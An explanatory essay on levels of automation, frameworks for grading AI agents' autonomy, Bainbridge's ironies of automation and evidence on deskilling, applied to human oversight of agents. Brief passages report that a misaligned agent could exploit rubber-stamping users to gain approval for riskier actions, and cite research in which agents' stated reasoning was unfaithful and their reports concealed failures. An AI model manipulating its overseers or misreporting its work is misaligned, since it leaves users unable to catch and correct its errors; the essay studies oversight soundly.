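# How much initiative an AI agent should take: levels of automation, Bainbridge's ironies, and whether wanting control means overseeing well

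## The automation scale, and what it has to do with AI agents

A level of automation describes how a person and a machine divide a task, from all human to all machine. Two researchers at MIT published the best-known scale of these levels in 1978, for undersea robots. The scale also fits AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running commands or using websites. An agent is built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it.

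A user asks a coding agent, which is an AI agent for work on software, to free some disk space in a project. The agent lists the folders, checks which files the program still uses, and writes a command that would delete 340 of the others. Its designer has already decided what it does next. It might print the command for the user to run, show the command and wait for approval, delete the files and then report what it deleted, or delete them and carry on without reporting it. If one of the files was the only copy of somebody's measurements, the user finds out at a different point depending on the designer's choice.

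The request for a yes is an approval prompt, in which the agent asks the user to allow or refuse one action before taking it. The four designs differ in the agent's initiative, meaning how much it decides and does without prior instruction or permission. They also differ in the chance they give the user for oversight, which means noticing that an agent is going wrong and correcting it in time. A user who reads an accurate report of the deletion ten minutes later has noticed the mistake but, without a backup, is too late to correct it.

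Initiative is different from ability, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) separate two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is how well a machine manages without help, and their example is a Roomba, which can vacuum a room unaided. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which they illustrate with the Mars Rover, a sophisticated machine that NASA's engineers controlled closely. Initiative belongs with self-directedness. A coding agent may be able to clean up a project alone but not have permission to delete any files.

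### Robots under the sea

The scale comes from a technical report by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed what engineers knew about controlling underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine with its own sensors and motors that a person operates remotely. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and the teleoperators of the day were clumsy and gave operators a poor view in murky water. A robot that could do the whole job alone would have solved the problem, but Sheridan and Verplank, as quoted by Johnson and colleagues, admitted that engineers lacked "such devices or the understanding to build such devices".

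So Sheridan and Verplank proposed two approaches in between. Levels of automation were meant to provide some of the benefit of an independent machine without requiring one. In supervisory control, a person assigns tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them.

An experimental arm at the same MIT laboratory shows how supervisory control worked in practice. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a short program to grip the nut, turn it half a revolution and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, returned to its starting position and tried again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. A coding agent works in the same kind of loop when it edits a program, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again.

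That loop is supervisory control in the strict sense. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe a person who sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then and receives information, while a computer senses and acts on the task by itself. They compare this to managing staff, where the supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps. With the coding agent, the user plans (decides that the project needs space), instructs (types the request), monitors (watches the commands go by), intervenes (stops a bad one) and learns (words the request more carefully next time).

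Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledged that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in such systems, because they are complex and partly independent. Ideally, they wrote, the system would give the supervisor all the information needed for a decision and no more, in the most understandable form. It would also call attention to trouble and lay out the likely results of each alternative. An approval prompt that shows only a deletion command falls far short of this demanding standard. Adding "12 of these files have no backup" would bring it closer.

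In their 1978 report, Sheridan and Verplank also predicted that as computers took over some of the operator's functions, the remaining ones would become more demanding. The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The operator still has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automating the rest of the job makes both duties harder.

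### The ten levels

Most people know the scale from a short list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), published 22 years after the original. The table below restates that list in plain words and applies each level to the coding agent.

| Level | Division of work | The coding agent and the files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything, without help. | The user finds and deletes the files by hand. The agent plays no part. |
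| 2 | The computer sets out all the options. | The agent lists every way to free space: each folder the user could delete, compress or move. |
| 3 | The computer cuts the options to a few. | The agent offers three: delete old build files, delete cached downloads, compress the logs. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option. | The agent recommends deleting the build files and prints the command. The user runs it, or doesn't. |
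| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves. | The agent shows an approval prompt and deletes the files after a yes. |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. | The agent announces that it will delete the files in 30 seconds and shows a stop button. |
| 7 | The computer acts and always reports afterwards. | The agent deletes the files, then lists what it removed. |
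| 8 | The computer acts and reports only on request. | The agent deletes the files and gives an account if the user asks for one. |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether to report. | The agent deletes the files and mentions it only if it rates the deletion as important. |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and disregards the person. | The agent clears files whenever it judges that the disk needs room, whatever the user thinks. |

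The designer's four choices from the opening case correspond to level 4 (suggest), level 5 (ask), level 7 (act and report) and levels 8 to 10 (act silently).

Some steps between levels matter more than others. Going from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the user doesn't reply, though it looks like a small convenience. If the user has gone to lunch, the level 5 agent waits, while the level 6 agent deletes the files. Going from level 6 to level 7 removes the user's last chance to stop the deletion before it happens, which hardly matters for a file that goes to the recycle bin but matters a great deal for a file with no copy. At levels 8 and 9 the agent does the same thing to the files as at level 7, and only the user's knowledge of it changes.

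Researchers still use the scale to sort software. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 systems for exploring data through charts, in which either the person or the software can make the next move. The systems fell at only five of the ten levels. In 20 of them the software offered a few options (level 3), and the most independent design acted and then informed the user (level 7). Designs that select and carry out an action by themselves were less explored in that field, but a coding agent routinely works this way and may run dozens of commands in a single job.

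### What the short list left out

The 1978 version was a three-page table. Johnson and colleagues, who reproduce part of it, think people have forgotten much of what was in it. It had one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows showing which function triggered which. The functions were requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it. By contrast, nearly every line of the short list has the computer as its subject, so the reader has to infer the person's share of the job.

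Some of the levels changed too. In the 2000 list, level 1 means no assistance from the computer. According to the summary of the original in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), at the lowest levels the person does all the work until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. That fits undersea work, where an operator on the surface cannot move the arm without a machine. It also fits a coding agent that only runs the exact deletion command the user typed, which has no obvious row in the 2000 list.

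The change at level 6 matters more for oversight. In the 1978 wording, the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the 2000 wording, the human gets a "restricted time to veto". A 30-second countdown meets the 2000 wording even if nobody could check 340 file names in that time, but it would then fail the 1978 wording, which requires enough time. Johnson and colleagues point out that the 1978 version also has a gap. Its description assumes that the person is watching and can stop the action, but the table's list of functions has no entry for stopping.

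Sheridan and Verplank titled their table "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step", and that title was the most important thing lost in later accounts. They applied a level to one decision, but later writers applied it to whole systems and teams. The narrower meaning is more useful for AI agents. A coding agent that reads files freely, asks before deleting them and never touches the company's live database has a separate level for each kind of action, so "how autonomous is this agent?" has no single answer unless you specify the action.

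Sheridan began shortening the scale before 2000. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, prints a list from Sheridan's 1992 book that is nearly identical to the 2000 version and calls it a simplified version of the 1978 scale. Later work has confused the original with the shortened list. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prints the list from 2000 under the name "Sheridan-Verplank levels" and faults it for putting human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, when a good design might have plenty of both. Part of that criticism applies more to the shortened list than to the original, which included the human's functions, though the original also ran along a single line from 1 to 10.

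### A description, with no recommendation in it

A higher level on the scale is not necessarily better or worse than a lower one. The scale describes ways to divide a decision, and choosing among them requires information the scale does not contain: how often the agent is wrong, how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can undo it, and what the person is likely to notice. Sheridan later expressed surprise that readers had taken the levels so seriously. Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about self-driving cars, cite a 2018 article in which Sheridan explained that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". Sheridan gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that did not suit their context. Parasuraman and colleagues did want to help designers decide what to automate, but for that purpose they added a framework that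 applies the levels separately to four stages of a task.

Even the order of the levels is debatable. Johnson and colleagues ask whether a machine that only gathers options has less power than one that selects among them, if the person has no other way to learn what the options are. For example, the coding agent at level 3 offered three ways to free space, and a user who picks one of them never learns about a fourth that would have deleted nothing.

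Inagaki's aviation examples suggest that the right level of automation depends on the decision, even within a cockpit. Inagaki places an airliner's collision-avoidance system at level 4, because it tells the pilots to climb or descend but cannot move the aircraft. Pilots should respond within five seconds, but they may ignore the advice when they are sure it is wrong. Leaving the decision to them is a safeguard, because the system sometimes gives unnecessary advice. In 1995, near Cali in Colombia, the crew of a Boeing 757 got a warning that they were close to the ground and began an emergency climb, but they didn't retract the speed brakes they had used for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a higher level of automation, with the brakes retracting automatically, could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes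 together.

Anyone who deploys an AI agent therefore has to decide which level of automation suits each kind of action it can take. The obvious shortcut is to ask the users, or let them choose the settings. This raises the question of whether the amount of control a person wants predicts the level at which they will catch the agent's mistakes.

There were early reasons for doubt. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. They cited a 1982 finding by Wood that relative novices may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows they would do it better and faster themselves. In *Automation*, a short essay on the future of human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), Sheridan urged the field to monitor what people do all day, as opposed to what they say they do or say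 they like.

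## Describing how much initiative an agent takes

Calling a travel-booking agent "autonomous" tells customers very little about what it does. The agent might search for flights and leave the choice to the user, or it might choose a flight, pay for it and send the receipt. We need to describe who does what before we can judge whether the agent takes too much initiative. Engineers have done this in two main ways. One splits the job into parts and grades the agent's initiative in each, and the other describes the role left to the user.

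### Four functions, each with its own level

In their 2000 model, Parasuraman and colleagues used a simple account of how people process information to split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do a little or a lot of each, so a system has a separate level of automation for each function instead of one overall level.

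At a low level of automation, a machine that gathers information might only point a camera where the operator wants it. At a high level, it filters what comes in, and the operator never sees what it filters out. Automated analysis ranges from extending a trend line a few minutes ahead to combining many measurements into one score. The ten levels of the automation scale mostly concern choosing and acting. The model's everyday example of automating an action is a photocopier. A basic one leaves the user to sort and staple the pages, while a more automated one does both.

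They argue that choosing the levels well matters because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A designer picks a provisional level for each function and asks how it would affect the person's workload, skills, situational awareness and tendency to over-rely on the machine. The designer then adjusts the levels after considering how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. People can agree on what the current levels are even if they disagree about what the levels should be.

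Suppose someone uses an AI agent to book a return flight to Lisbon for a conference. At first the agent has to ask before it pays for anything. Then the user gets tired of the prompts and changes one setting to let it spend up to $400 without asking. The table shows the agent's grades before and after the change, for a flight that costs $380.

| Function | What the agent does | Level when it must ask before paying | Level when it can spend up to $400 |
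|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Searches four booking sites and keeps the flights that fit the dates | High | High |
| Analysing it | Adds the baggage fees and ranks the flights by total price | High | High |
| Choosing an action | Picks one flight | Medium: the user can refuse it at the approval prompt | High: the user learns of the choice afterwards |
| Carrying it out | Fills in the passenger's details and pays | Medium: it waits for a yes before paying | High: it pays, then sends the receipt |

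The setting concerned only payment, but changing it also raised the level of automation for choosing the flight, because the payment approval prompt had been the user's only chance to turn the flight down. Someone grading the agent from its list of settings could easily miss this.

The two functions at the top of the table kept their levels, but mistakes in them now matter more. Suppose the agent overlooks one airline's charge for cabin bags and ranks that airline's flight as the cheapest. A user who knows the airline might notice the mistake when prompted, but without a prompt the user finds out at the airport. The table also shows that even with the prompt, the agent decided which flights to leave out and the user saw only the one it picked.

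### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers built it to operate without user involvement, which is close to what initiative means here. They grade autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To compare the roles, they use the same agent model, tools, computer and request for each. The request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

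| User's role | How the agent handles the request | What the interface must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code. | A way to call on the agent or approve its suggestions before it acts, with the planning left to the user |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, for example with the agent reading reports while the user analyses data. | A shared view of progress, and a way to pass control back and forth |
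| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further. | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no |
| Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. | Approval prompts for consequential actions, and settings for when it must ask |
| Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read a log of what it did. | An emergency off switch |

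The roles are numbered from 1 to 5, but their names are less likely to be confused with levels on the older ten-level scale. Level 5 on that scale is an approval prompt, whereas Feng and colleagues use level 5 for an agent that takes no input once it has started.

The interface requirements show what the user loses at each step. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any point and edit it directly. A consultant may be unable to do either, and has to pause the agent and message it to ask for changes. The step from consultant to approver is subtler, because the user still has a say but the agent now works out the options. With a consultant, the agent asks what the user wants from the finished report. With an approver, it decides on a casual document with bullet points, asks the user to confirm that, and offers other formats if the user says no.

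You can't tell from a role how much damage an agent could do. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that can browse the web and run code but keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. So a useful description of an agent lists its tools and what it can change with them.

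The five roles are easier to explain to a user than four separate grades, and designers can use them to decide which controls to build, but they lose some detail. For example, the travel-booking agent's user was an approver at first. After the change of setting, the user is still an approver for a $420 flight but close to an observer for a $380 one.

### Where 30 products stood at the end of 2025

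*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to grade real products this way. It documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The index uses the five roles, and Feng worked on both projects. It covers 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a web browser or a whole device, and 13 enterprise platforms, on which companies build agents for work such as sales and customer support.

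With the chat assistants, the user was mostly an operator, collaborator or consultant. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carried out one set of actions and then waited for the next message. Browser agents took the most initiative, with the user as approver or observer. Once Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent had its instructions, the user couldn't easily steer it until it finished.

On the enterprise platforms, the user's role differs between building an agent and running it. Employees building an agent set its triggers and limits by hand, and they remain operators or collaborators even when AI helps them. Once deployed, the agent may start by itself when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and work without involvement from the employees who built it or anyone else. Staufer and colleagues placed the user's role for these deployed agents anywhere from consultant to observer.

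The actions that required the user's approval varied by type of product. Three command-line agents, which users instruct by typing text, required confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked for approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Five of the 30 products offered a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live.

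Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of the 30 agents. They found no documented stop option for four others that execute tasks autonomously. One of the four was HubSpot's Breeze, whose deployed agents they placed at the observer level when events trigger them automatically. Feng and colleagues consider an off switch the only essential control for an observer.

The researchers based these findings on documentation and, where they could, demonstrations, but they didn't test how the agents behaved. They asked every company for corrections, and only four sent substantive comments. They included only products that reached at least the collaborator level in some mode, so we can't tell from the index how common simpler assistants are. The index also describes the products as they were a year ago, and most of them had been released or gained major new abilities in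 the two years before that.

The wide variation in level within a single product seems likely to last. In an ordinary chat the user is an operator, while a "deep research" request in the same window can make them anything from a consultant to an observer. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of such products may not anticipate when a request will trigger real actions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes some evidence of this confusion from a study by Shome and colleagues, in which participants were unsure of their role while working with an agent. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to send a prompt because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do with it.

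### Are levels worth keeping?

Many researchers who study how people work with machines think that levels of automation do more harm than good. The dispute peaked in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, some of which appeared online in 2017. In the opening article, David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop the idea, listed criticisms of it but defended it. Other researchers replied.

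One complaint is that a single number doesn't show how the parts of a job depend on each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had made this point since 2011. In the travel-booking example, the user's check on the flight depended on the prompt for the payment, and an overall grade for the agent would not have shown that. According to the summary in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), Johnson and colleagues proposed in the special issue that automation be designed around its interaction with people, and that designers analyse who depends on whom before deciding what to automate.

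Another complaint is that levels divide a continuum into steps. In Kaber's summary, Miller accepted that this can show some of the ways automation affects human performance, but argued that it leaves out details a designer needs. For example, an agent that can spend $40 without asking and one that can spend $4,000 have the same level for any purchase under their limits, though most people would regard them as very different agents. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* cites another criticism from Kaber's opening article, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. If a user approves a bad booking that the agent recommended, knowing that this was level 5 doesn't settle who should pay for it.

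*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* was the harshest reply. It was written by Jamieson and Skraaning, who had spent years studying operators in realistic simulators. It quotes a US aviation report on airlines that had trained their pilots with a strict ladder of automation levels. Several of the airlines dropped the ladder after concluding that it assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different ways, and these combinations often can't be ranked from lower to higher. Those airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

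Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. A software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger reviewed the levels and asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody said yes.

AI agents, like cockpit automation, are hard to rank on a single scale of autonomy. Permissions to read files, run commands, visit websites and spend money are usually separate settings. A coding agent that can run commands without asking but can't browse the web ranks neither above nor below one that can browse the web but has to ask before each command.

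More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning saw little sign that a system's level of automation predicts how well people perform with it in complex work. Researchers had hoped it would, but much of their support came from laboratory tasks. Of 18 studies in a 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues, only four included participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the concept of levels itself was at fault, and doubted that more detailed levels would predict any better.

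The defenders conceded some points. Sheridan, in a 2018 article, denied that the levels were ever a recipe for design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could answer some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens's version centers on the degree of automation, which combines the four functions with their levels. A system has a higher degree if it does more within a function or takes on later functions, such as choosing and acting. This again produces a single ranking, but from a fuller description.

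Endsley, who also developed levels of automation, kept them but made them one design choice among several, alongside the interface and how person and machine interact. In the slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley sets a separate level for each function, such as recognising objects or assigning targets, and lets the level for a task change as needs change. A travel-booking agent built this way might book routine trips alone but go back to asking the user when a strike disrupts flights.

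Kaber wanted more detailed levels, with descriptions of how people respond to each. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber wanted to keep levels because they are handy and because researchers had nothing better to offer designers. The two critics replied that a model that predicts badly isn't handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to ignore the evidence against a theory. In the 2019 talk, Kaber offered something of a compromise. Designers would use levels at the start of a project to work out which divisions of labour are feasible, then add several of the critics' methods, including Johnson and colleagues' analysis of dependence, as the design became more detailed.

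As of 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning had the stronger argument about prediction, because defenders of levels of automation needed evidence from complex work and had very little. Levels are still useful for description. In Kaber's summary, even Cummings, who saw no other use for them in design, accepted that they can classify systems. Someone about to deploy an agent needs that classification to understand what they have.

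The airlines' experience is evidence against describing a whole system with one level, but it's much weaker evidence against describing each kind of action and each function separately, as the table for the travel-booking agent does. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this approach and warned that if researchers keep splitting the levels up, they'll end up with descriptions of unique situations instead of general predictions that help designers. That's a serious problem for a science of automation, but a much smaller one for a company with a single agent to configure, because its situation is unique anyway.

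### Nominal and actual level

Describing an agent by its design and settings gives its nominal level. Its actual level depends on how the agent and a particular user divide the work, and it can be quite different.

Suppose a coding agent asks before every command and sends 50 approval prompts in an afternoon. The user reads the first five carefully, finds nothing wrong, and clicks yes on the other 45 without reading them. The agent is nominally at level 5 on the ten-level scale, because it acts only with approval. But if the user later reads the agent's list of what it did, the agent in effect ran those 45 commands at level 7, where it acts and then reports. If the user looks at the list only when something breaks, it was closer to level 8.

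The prompts still have some use when the user approves them without reading. The agent has to wait while the user is at lunch, and the user can start reading again at any time. But neither helps if the 31st command is destructive and the user is still clicking through the prompts.

Feng and colleagues treat this "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents whose users are approvers. They add that a misaligned agent, whose objective conflicts with its user's, could take advantage of a disengaged user and gradually get approval for riskier actions. They also give an example of why nominal levels can mislead people who assess risk. One agent can earn money entirely by itself, while another can do so only if its user gives one simple approval. The second agent would appear safer in a test run without a user, but Feng and colleagues argue that the risks are similar in practice.

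Oversight can also be closer than a high nominal level implies. A user might let an agent act freely but watch its commands and stop it at the first odd one. That user oversees the agent more closely than the person who clicked through 45 prompts. The actual level can therefore differ between two people with identical settings, or for one person between the morning and the end of the day.

Feng and colleagues propose two ways to establish an agent's level more reliably than by taking the developer's word. An autonomy certificate would state the maximum level at which an agent can operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. An independent body would issue it after private tests, and the developer would have to renew it if the tools or environment changed. To find the level, testers could run an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help.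 If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. Its grade depends on the least user involvement it needed to get there.

This is an improvement on reading the settings, but it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, not how much initiative it takes. A clumsy agent that never consults anyone could fail the first round and be rated at a lower level than a competent agent that acts just as freely. The test would also miss rubber stamping, because a standby user who approved everything unread would still count as an approver if the agent finished its tasks. To find out whether the user was actually reviewing the work, testers would need another method, such as planting an error that an attentive user would refuse.

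Staufer and colleagues graded the 30 products in their index from documentation, so those grades are nominal too. A coding agent that asks before every command would keep its grade even if all its users stopped reading the prompts.

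## What Bainbridge's ironies predict for the person left in charge

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is about the people who operate automated industrial plants. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what you'd expect. Automation is meant to make a plant depend less on its operator, but it can leave the operator less fit for the work that remains. Bainbridge's argument suggests that the user who clicked through 45 approval prompts without reading them may not have been unusually careless.

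Suppose a company gives its supplier invoices to an AI agent. A clerk used to process 60 a day by hand. Now the agent matches each invoice to an order and pays it. The clerk handles the three or four a day that the agent can't match, and has to notice if the agent pays an invoice it shouldn't.

### The argument, step by step

Bainbridge started with the designers, who may see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, such as the clerk's odd invoices. These can be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about how to support. The operator also has to monitor the automation and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

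People are bad at monitoring for rare events. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

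Taking over from automation is hard partly because unused skills decay. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal operation.

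The other reason is that the operator doesn't know what has been going on. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that. Researchers now call this supervisor "out of the loop", meaning no longer aware enough of what the automation is doing to step in. They have tested the effect by making automation fail on purpose.

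Bainbridge thought a further irony was more serious. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check them. A computer following fixed rules can work faster and consider more factors than a person, so the operator can't verify in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, but lacks the judgement to justify preferring a different one.

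Finally, the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. In the invoice example, the current clerk knows what each supplier normally charges, but a successor who has only watched the agent may not.

These steps are partly independent. A clerk could miss a wrong payment by not looking at it, however expert they are, or by looking closely without knowing what a right payment looks like.

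### What carries over to AI agents

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three domains that depend on technology, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. AI agents differ from the plants of 1983 in more than speed, though, and the differences affect some steps of Bainbridge's argument more than others.

The tasks left to the person are less predictable with an AI agent than in an automated plant. A plant's designers could decide in advance that start-up would be manual, and train people for it. An agent takes open-ended requests, so its user may discover what it can't do only when it gets stuck or makes a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users also have to pursue their own goal with the agent while judging whether each of its steps is safe and accurate.

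Monitoring an agent also differs from watching a quiet dial, because plans, commands and results arrive faster than a person can review them. Nearly all of them are fine, however. An approval prompt forces the user to respond, as the operator's log did, but *Looks Fine to Me (2026)* warns that a user can stay involved without overseeing effectively. Bainbridge's premise about rare events therefore still applies, even though the supervisor of an agent may be busy all day.

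Taking over from an AI agent is often much easier than taking over in Bainbridge's hardest cases, which were processes that nobody can simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. The clerk can hold the day's payments and spend half an hour finding out what happened. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, so being able to pause the agent helps. But pausing is only useful once someone has noticed a problem, and it can't bring back money that has already gone to a fraudster. This step of the argument still applies fully to actions that can't be undone.

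The step about checking a better decision-maker changes the most. Bainbridge was discussing decisions that designers could specify completely. Much of an agent's work can't be specified that way, and the person may know something relevant that the agent doesn't, such as that the company is in a dispute with one supplier. Some results are also easier to check than to produce. The clerk can compare a payment with the signed order in a minute, whatever method the agent used to match them. But someone checking a long report or a large program may have no single correct version to compare it with.

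An agent can also describe its reasoning in ordinary language on request. Bainbridge wanted a computer whose decisions operators had to check in detail to decide by methods and at a speed they could follow, so that they could trace where they disagreed with it. An agent's explanations would meet that demand if they were accurate, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which the stated reasoning did not reflect what drove the agent's actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. So if the agent reports that an invoice matches order 4471, the clerk still has to open the order to check.

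One way to check an agent is with an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. This helps while it works, but like an alarm that nobody monitors, it can fail without anyone noticing. It may also weaken the checking skills of the people who back it up. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that chooses how much to spend on keeping its staff good at checking. In the model, a better automated checker makes human skill less valuable on ordinary days, so the organisation spends less on maintaining it.

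In the model's numerical example, an organisation with the most informative checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, against 86.8% for one with the least informative checker. But the first organisation has stopped all routine practice, so it catches only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, against 75.0% for the second. The gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods because retraining starts at once. These figures come from a model, not from observing a real organisation. They do show that skill can disappear without anyone being complacent, since cutting practice can be the cheapest policy even for managers who foresee the loss.

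### Does routine use of AI erode skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors' performance is commonly measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the AI was randomly on or off depending on the date. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

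The choice between AI days and non-AI days was random, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggested that the workload could be responsible. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they too list the change in patient numbers as a possible confounder.

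It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just made less effort. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience. When Budzyń and colleagues discuss other changes over time, they argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, AI is unlikely to have eroded those skills so quickly. The doctors also did almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period, so they were hardly out of practice. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a problem for oversight, but more practice might not fix it.

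*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the table's rates can be compared within each row but not between countries.

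| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on days between AI days | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not studied |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not studied | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first period and the last in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest loss is possible. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of experience in between, which could have masked a loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. Both results are consistent with that explanation, but also with AI having had little to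 do with the Polish decline.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study and called it an early signal, which seems right. Evidence from aviation is older and mostly observational, but it helps show which skills are at risk. According to Gan and Gan's summary, simulator research by Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. The skills used to supervise an AI agent are almost all thinking skills.

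### Will the next supervisors learn the job?

The evidence is stronger for Bainbridge's worry about successors, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

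The largest gap was in debugging, the skill a supervisor of a coding agent needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it had to fix more of its own mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

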